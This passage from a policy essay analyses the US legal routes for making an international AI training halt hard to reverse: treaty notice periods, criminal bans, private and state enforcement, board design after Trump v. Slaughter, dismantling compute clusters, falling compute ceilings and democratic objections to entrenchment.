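The formula also covers only formal exits unless $p$ includes the risk that governments secretly breach the rules or stop enforcing them. Thirty years is a guess about how long safety research would take. If the research took fifteen years, a halt with one indispensable party and a 5 per cent annual risk would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting long enough.

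## How an AI halt could be made hard to reverse, and the case against doing so

Suppose an American president agrees to a halt with China and most other countries in 2030. Her successor takes office on 20 January 2033 and wants to end it that same day. A company in Virginia has the chips for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, and wants to start it. The obstacles they face depend on the legal form the first president chose for the halt.

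The table assumes that a country must give 90 days' notice to withdraw from the executive agreement, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and twelve months' notice to withdraw from the treaty, as in the MIRI draft. The statute against withdrawal copies section 1250A, the US law restricting withdrawal from NATO.

| Form of the halt | Lawful steps to end it | Who must agree | Earliest lawful end | Could the successor just let training resume? |
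|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Announce the end | The president | 20 January 2033 | Yes, lawfully |
| Executive agreement | Send notice, wait 90 days | The president, though scholars dispute this if Congress approved the agreement | 20 April 2033 | Yes, in breach of the agreement |
| Treaty with twelve months' notice | Send notice, wait a year | The president, on the mainstream view | 20 January 2034 | Yes, in breach of the treaty |
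| The treaty plus a statute barring withdrawal | Warn Congress 180 days ahead, win approval, send notice, wait a year | The president, and either two thirds of the senators present or both houses | July 2034, or early 2034 if Congress waives the warning | Yes, in breach of the treaty |
| The treaty plus a free-standing criminal ban | Send notice, wait a year, repeal the ban | The president for the treaty; a House majority and usually 60 senators for the ban | 20 January 2034 | Only by refusing to enforce the ban |
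| Constitutional amendment | Ratify a second amendment | Two thirds of each house and 38 states | End of April 2033, at record speed | Only by refusing to enforce it |

The last date looks odd because repealing an amendment could in theory be quicker than leaving a treaty. In 1971 the states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in 100 days. But repeal is also the least likely exit, because thirteen states could block it. The first president would probably never have got her amendment passed, either. Reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the past half-century, and *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that every one failed.

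In the first four rows, no American law stops the company unless the treaty is self-executing, so the successor could probably let the run begin on his first day in office without issuing an order. A statute barring withdrawal would not help, because the United States would remain a party to the treaty while violating it.

The criminal ban puts the company at risk even if the successor tells prosecutors to bring no cases, as Trump did with TikTok, because the run would still be a crime. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so if the successor served one term, an attorney general who took office in January 2037 could still charge the executives for a run made in 2033. The executives would want a pardon before he left office. They would also want a letter from the Justice Department, because courts have sometimes refused to convict people after officials told them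 their conduct was lawful. Congress could lengthen the five years, but the threat of later prosecution may not deter much, since TikTok's partners relied on such a letter despite enormous potential penalties.

### Letting others enforce the ban

The MIRI drafts focus on inspections and chips and leave most domestic enforcement to each country. The ideas in this part are inferences from the cases, mainly that of the TikTok law, which only the attorney general could enforce.

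Congress could let other people sue the company directly. The Clean Water Act, for example, lets people harmed by pollution sue the polluter when the government does nothing. A plaintiff would ask a judge to stop the Virginia run, without having to show that the Justice Department was wrong to ignore it. A pardon would not end the suit, because it would be civil.

The plaintiff would still need to show a concrete injury. In 2000 the Supreme Court let environmental groups sue over pollution in a South Carolina river because some of their members had stopped fishing and swimming there. A risk shared by everyone on Earth would probably not count. A rival AI company that had obeyed the ceiling and was losing customers would have a better claim, but it might not sue. It might prefer to break the ceiling too, and neither Alphabet nor Meta, which compete with TikTok, sued when the government did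 not enforce the TikTok ban.

A bounty might let private plaintiffs meet the injury requirement. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a firm that has cheated the government and keep a share of the money, and the Supreme Court has accepted that this share gives the person standing. But the Justice Department can step into such a case and ask the judge to dismiss it, and the successor's officials would presumably do so.

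State attorneys general would be harder for a president to stop, since they do not answer to the president. Federal law already lets them enforce some federal rules, including one that protects children's data online. A state could also pass its own ban. If Virginia made the training run a state crime, the president could not pardon anyone for it.

The company might then move the run to a state without a ban. The Justice Department might sue Virginia, as it has sued New York over that state's climate law. Congress could weaken the department's foreign policy argument by stating in the original halt statute that states may keep the same ceiling whether or not the treaty is in force. The successor would then need Congress to delete that sentence. States can reverse their own policies, though, as New York did during Prohibition.

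Federal money could persuade more states to take part. In 1984 Congress passed a law withholding some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. Congress could likewise withhold funds from states that didn't ban training above the ceiling, as long as the sum was not so large that a court would call it coercion. It could also forbid federal agencies to buy AI services from a company that had broken the ceiling. But federal officials apply these conditions, so the successor could have them keep paying a state that had dropped its ban, or certify that the Virginia company had complied.

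### A board the president can dismiss

Congress could once have given enforcement of a halt to an independent board whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ruled out most versions of this in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026. It held that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them.

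The ruling covers only that commission, but its reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority counted issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court for the United States as executive powers. A board that licensed training runs would probably do all three. The reasoning may also threaten bounty suits, because the plaintiff sues on the government's behalf.

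The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a board created by Congress in 2030 would not have.

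So the successor could dismiss the whole board on his first day. Congress can still set rules for how a board acts, and the Congressional Research Service lists quorums and supermajority votes among the remaining options. It warns that these can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all, but that could help keep a halt in place. For example, the statute could ban every run above the ceiling unless four of the board's five members approve an exception, with empty seats counting against approval. If the successor dismissed two members who opposed him, the other three could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements.

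That might gain only a few months, because a bare majority of senators can confirm a nominee. A board without enough members could not punish the Virginia company either.

Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress might need veto-proof majorities to take back powers it had given to agencies, since a president would probably veto any reduction in his own power. This is a good reason to write the ceiling into the statute and leave the board little discretion, because any discretion it had in 2030 would pass to the successor in 2033.

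### Dismantling the clusters

Posner and Vermeule compare two laws that keep bicycles out of a park. One bans bicycles and says that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban. The other replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority could easily change the second law, but it would still have to pay for new paths. Dismantling large computing clusters would make a halt hard to reverse in the same way, because a later government that repealed the halt would still have to rebuild them.

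The AI governance literature covers control of chips in much more detail than domestic enforcement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give each country 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into facilities it has declared to an international agency. The agency could limit how fast the chips exchange data, so that they could still run existing models but would be poor at large-scale training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the country would have to switch them off.

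Moving the chips into a few buildings helps inspectors, but it would also help a later president who wanted to end the halt. If he expelled the inspectors and removed the limits, he might control more computing power than any single company had in 2030. Destroying the chips or keeping them abroad under joint control would avoid this, but hospitals and banks would lose some of the computing they were still allowed to use. The president could also order new chips, but that would take longer than writing to prosecutors to stop enforcement, and other governments would notice it much more easily.

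### A layered package

A halt could combine these safeguards. No country has tried the combination, and only part of it comes from proposals written for AI.

| Safeguard | Where the idea comes from | What the successor would need to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice, with clusters dismantled before exit | The MIRI drafts | Patience, or willingness to breach the treaty |
| A Senate condition or statute against withdrawal | Inferred from Open Skies and NATO | Approval from legislators, or courts that decline to rule |
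| A criminal ban in the statute's own words, with no national security waiver | Inferred from chemical weapons and the Iran sanctions | A repeal, or prosecutors who look away |
| Suits by rivals and states, and state bans | Inferred from TikTok | A repeal, or judges who find no standing |
| Exceptions only by four votes out of five | Inferred from the options left after *Slaughter* | New members and a Senate majority to confirm them |
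| Clusters already dismantled or under joint control | Largely the MIRI drafts | Money and time to rebuild |

Suppose the successor's party has 52 senators and a small House majority. On 20 January he sends the notice, dismisses the board and tells prosecutors to stand down. Virginia's attorney general sues the company that week under the federal statute and asks for an injunction. The successor's allies introduce a bill to repeal the ban, but they are eight votes short of ending a filibuster. The company therefore has no legal way to start the training run. To start it illegally, it would have to find chips and then defy a judge.

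If 51 of those senators agree to abolish the filibuster, Congress could repeal the ban, the right to sue and the limit on withdrawal within weeks, and override Virginia's law in the same act. Only the missing chips and the reaction of other countries would then slow the company. The package therefore makes it much harder for a president to end the halt alone, but would do little to stop a president and Congress who agree to end it.

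### Strict terms and willingness to join

Governments may refuse to join an agreement they cannot easily leave. Helfer, who counted treaty exits, compares an exit clause to insurance, because a state will promise more if it can leave a bargain that turns out badly. China's leaders might fear that the United States would cheat while China waited out a notice period, and American senators would have the same worry about China.

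The thirty-year odds in the previous section show how much this can matter. If strict terms cut each leading country's annual risk of leaving from 1 to 0.2 per cent, the chance that both stay rises from about 55 to 89 per cent. But suppose the strict terms also cut the chance that both countries join from 50 to 25 per cent. The chance of getting a halt that lasts then falls:

$$0.50 \times 0.55 \approx 0.28 \qquad 0.25 \times 0.89 \approx 0.22$$

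With these invented figures, the strict terms are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of joining by less than about 38 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

One reply is to put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only parties may own AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. That seems plausible for countries that import their chips. But the restriction does not help bring in the United States and China themselves, because the coalition that would exclude them would not exist until they had joined.

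Negotiators could instead let a party suspend its obligations at once if inspectors confirmed that another party was training above the ceiling, but require five years' notice to leave for any other reason. If the successor gave notice in January 2033, the United States would still be a member in January 2037, when the winner of the 2036 election could cancel the notice. The five-year figure is inferred from the US exits from the Paris Agreement and the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect within weeks of a presidential election. It is much longer than the twelve months in the drafts. The notice period would not slow a president who was willing to breach the agreement.

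### Ceilings that go stale

A compute ceiling limits a model's abilities only indirectly. Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms and data improve, developers get rapidly more capable models from the same amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every $h$ years. To hold that ability constant, the ceiling after $t$ years would have to be

$$C(t) = 10^{24} \times 2^{-t/h}$$

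If $h$ is two years, the ceiling has to fall to about $10^{22}$ after thirteen years and about $3 \times 10^{19}$ after thirty. The drafts require no monitoring of runs below $10^{22}$. They also ban research into better training methods, which should slow the decline, but other scientific work would probably still produce some improvements.

The limit on unmonitored clusters would need to fall too. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100 chips have a theoretical top speed of about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. At that speed they would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, but only about a week to reach $10^{22}$. If a run of $10^{22}$ operations became dangerous, someone could complete it on chips that inspectors had no duty to visit.

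So the ceiling has to be adjustable, which means it can also be raised. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the decision to an Executive Council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If members cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the ceiling. Two thirds of the council could also allow larger runs for particular purposes, such as medical technology.

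The veto in the other MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, helps prevent the council from raising the ceiling, but it also lets the successor stop the other members from lowering it. Negotiators could combine the two rules, letting a majority lower the ceiling but requiring unanimity to raise it. I have not seen this in either draft. An American statute could do something similar by fixing the maximum at $10^{24}$ and letting an agency set only lower limits. The successor's officials could then cancel earlier reductions, but could not raise the limit above Congress's figure.

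Congress could still raise the ceiling it had set. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped part of federal spending for ten years, but Congress relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018, each time for two years' budgets (Doran 2018, *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*). Legislators who would never vote to repeal a halt might likewise agree to raise its ceiling slightly every few years.

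### How a halt would end

A halt could also turn out to be mistaken, or outlast the need for it. If researchers learned to control superintelligent systems in 2040, for example, every further year of the halt would needlessly delay useful medicines and other inventions.

Scher and colleagues set the goal that superintelligence can be developed safely, but a court or legislature could not apply that as a test. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no end date, and any party can block a change to its main text by voting against it, so one small country could keep the ban formally in place against the wishes of all the others.

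A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Both are sensible conditions for ending a halt, but somebody has to decide when they are met. If the president decides, a later president could appoint sympathetic scientists and declare a consensus within a month of taking office. An automatic trigger can be just as bad. Congress included one in the American ban on nuclear testing, and India's tests ended the ban.

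An expiry date would at least be clear, but it would let a minority of senators end the halt. Under a permanent statute, 41 senators can use the filibuster to block repeal. If the statute instead expired in 2045 unless Congress renewed it, 41 senators could block the renewal.

A panel of scientists whom the parties appoint jointly might work better. If the panel found that the conditions had been met, both houses of Congress would have to vote on ending the ban within, say, 60 days, and no senator could filibuster. Congress has used a commission in a roughly similar way to close military bases. As Posner and Vermeule explain, members agreed that some bases should close, but each expected to give in to local voters, so they handed the choice to people outside Congress. Members voting on AI would face heavy pressure from companies, and the panel's finding could help them resist that pressure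 or lift the ban without seeming to give in to it. The panel could fail too, if one government told its appointees never to agree.

### Binding later majorities

Even a halt with good conditions for ending it would let people in 2030 restrict what a majority could do in 2050. Posner and Vermeule defend such restrictions in general, arguing that a legislature should be free to pass a law that only two thirds of each house can repeal, because this lets a government make promises that others will believe. A lender might charge less interest, for example, if a later government could not easily refuse to repay. Similarly, a foreign government might be more willing to give up its own AI programme if a later government here could not easily end the halt.

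The usual objection to letting a legislature bind its successors is that every legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule answer that if each one may bind the next, they all have the same power. Earlier legislatures also shape later ones' choices by borrowing money or digging up paths. And sunset clauses, which are widely accepted, end a law even if a later majority would have kept it.

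They also consider the fear that nobody could get rid of a bad law. They reply that a reckless majority can already abolish the military or give away the treasury, and that Congress is unlikely to bind later Congresses without a strong consensus. This is less reassuring for a halt, because Congress might pass one in the weeks after an AI disaster, when there was a strong consensus but little time to think.

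Levinson and Sachs likewise call the case for policing formal entrenchment but not its informal equivalents "uneasy". But the gravel path makes bicycles more expensive for a later majority, whereas the two-thirds rule changes how much each vote counts. One senator who wants to keep the halt cancels out two who want to end it.

That inequality is the basis of the democratic objection. Goldoni (2014), in *Political Constitutionalism and the Question of Constitution-Making*, sets out the view that when people reasonably disagree, respecting them equally means giving their opinions equal weight. He adds that they also disagree about outcomes, so a rule's supporters cannot defend it just by saying it produces good results. Tremmel (2017), in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, argues that everyone who lives under a constitution should be able to influence it. A child who was ten in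 2030 could not vote until 2038. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* calls the chance to contest laws and replace them through new majorities a crucial feature of democracy, one that entrenchment restricts.

Supporters of a halt can reply that voters in 2050 could lift a mistaken halt, even if they had to win two thirds of the Senate, but could not undo a training run that caused human extinction. This argument is strong for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial, but it will not persuade people who think the risk is tiny, and the two-thirds rule would give their votes less weight. Delay also does irreversible harm, since people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

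The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because Congress probably cannot bind its successors as Posner and Vermeule want. Doran argues that the Constitution lets each house set its own rules, so if a later Congress ignored a two-thirds requirement, its decision would stand. He calls such binding "hard entrenchment" and thinks it is probably impossible in federal statutes. Congress can still use "soft entrenchment", which makes repeal harder without preventing it.

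The democratic objection applies most clearly to a constitutional amendment and to a rule that only two thirds of the Senate can approve withdrawal. It is much weaker against suits by states or rival companies, because those suits would stop the successor from ignoring a law that Congress had passed and not repealed. A majority of voters in 2033 might well support that law even though he did not.
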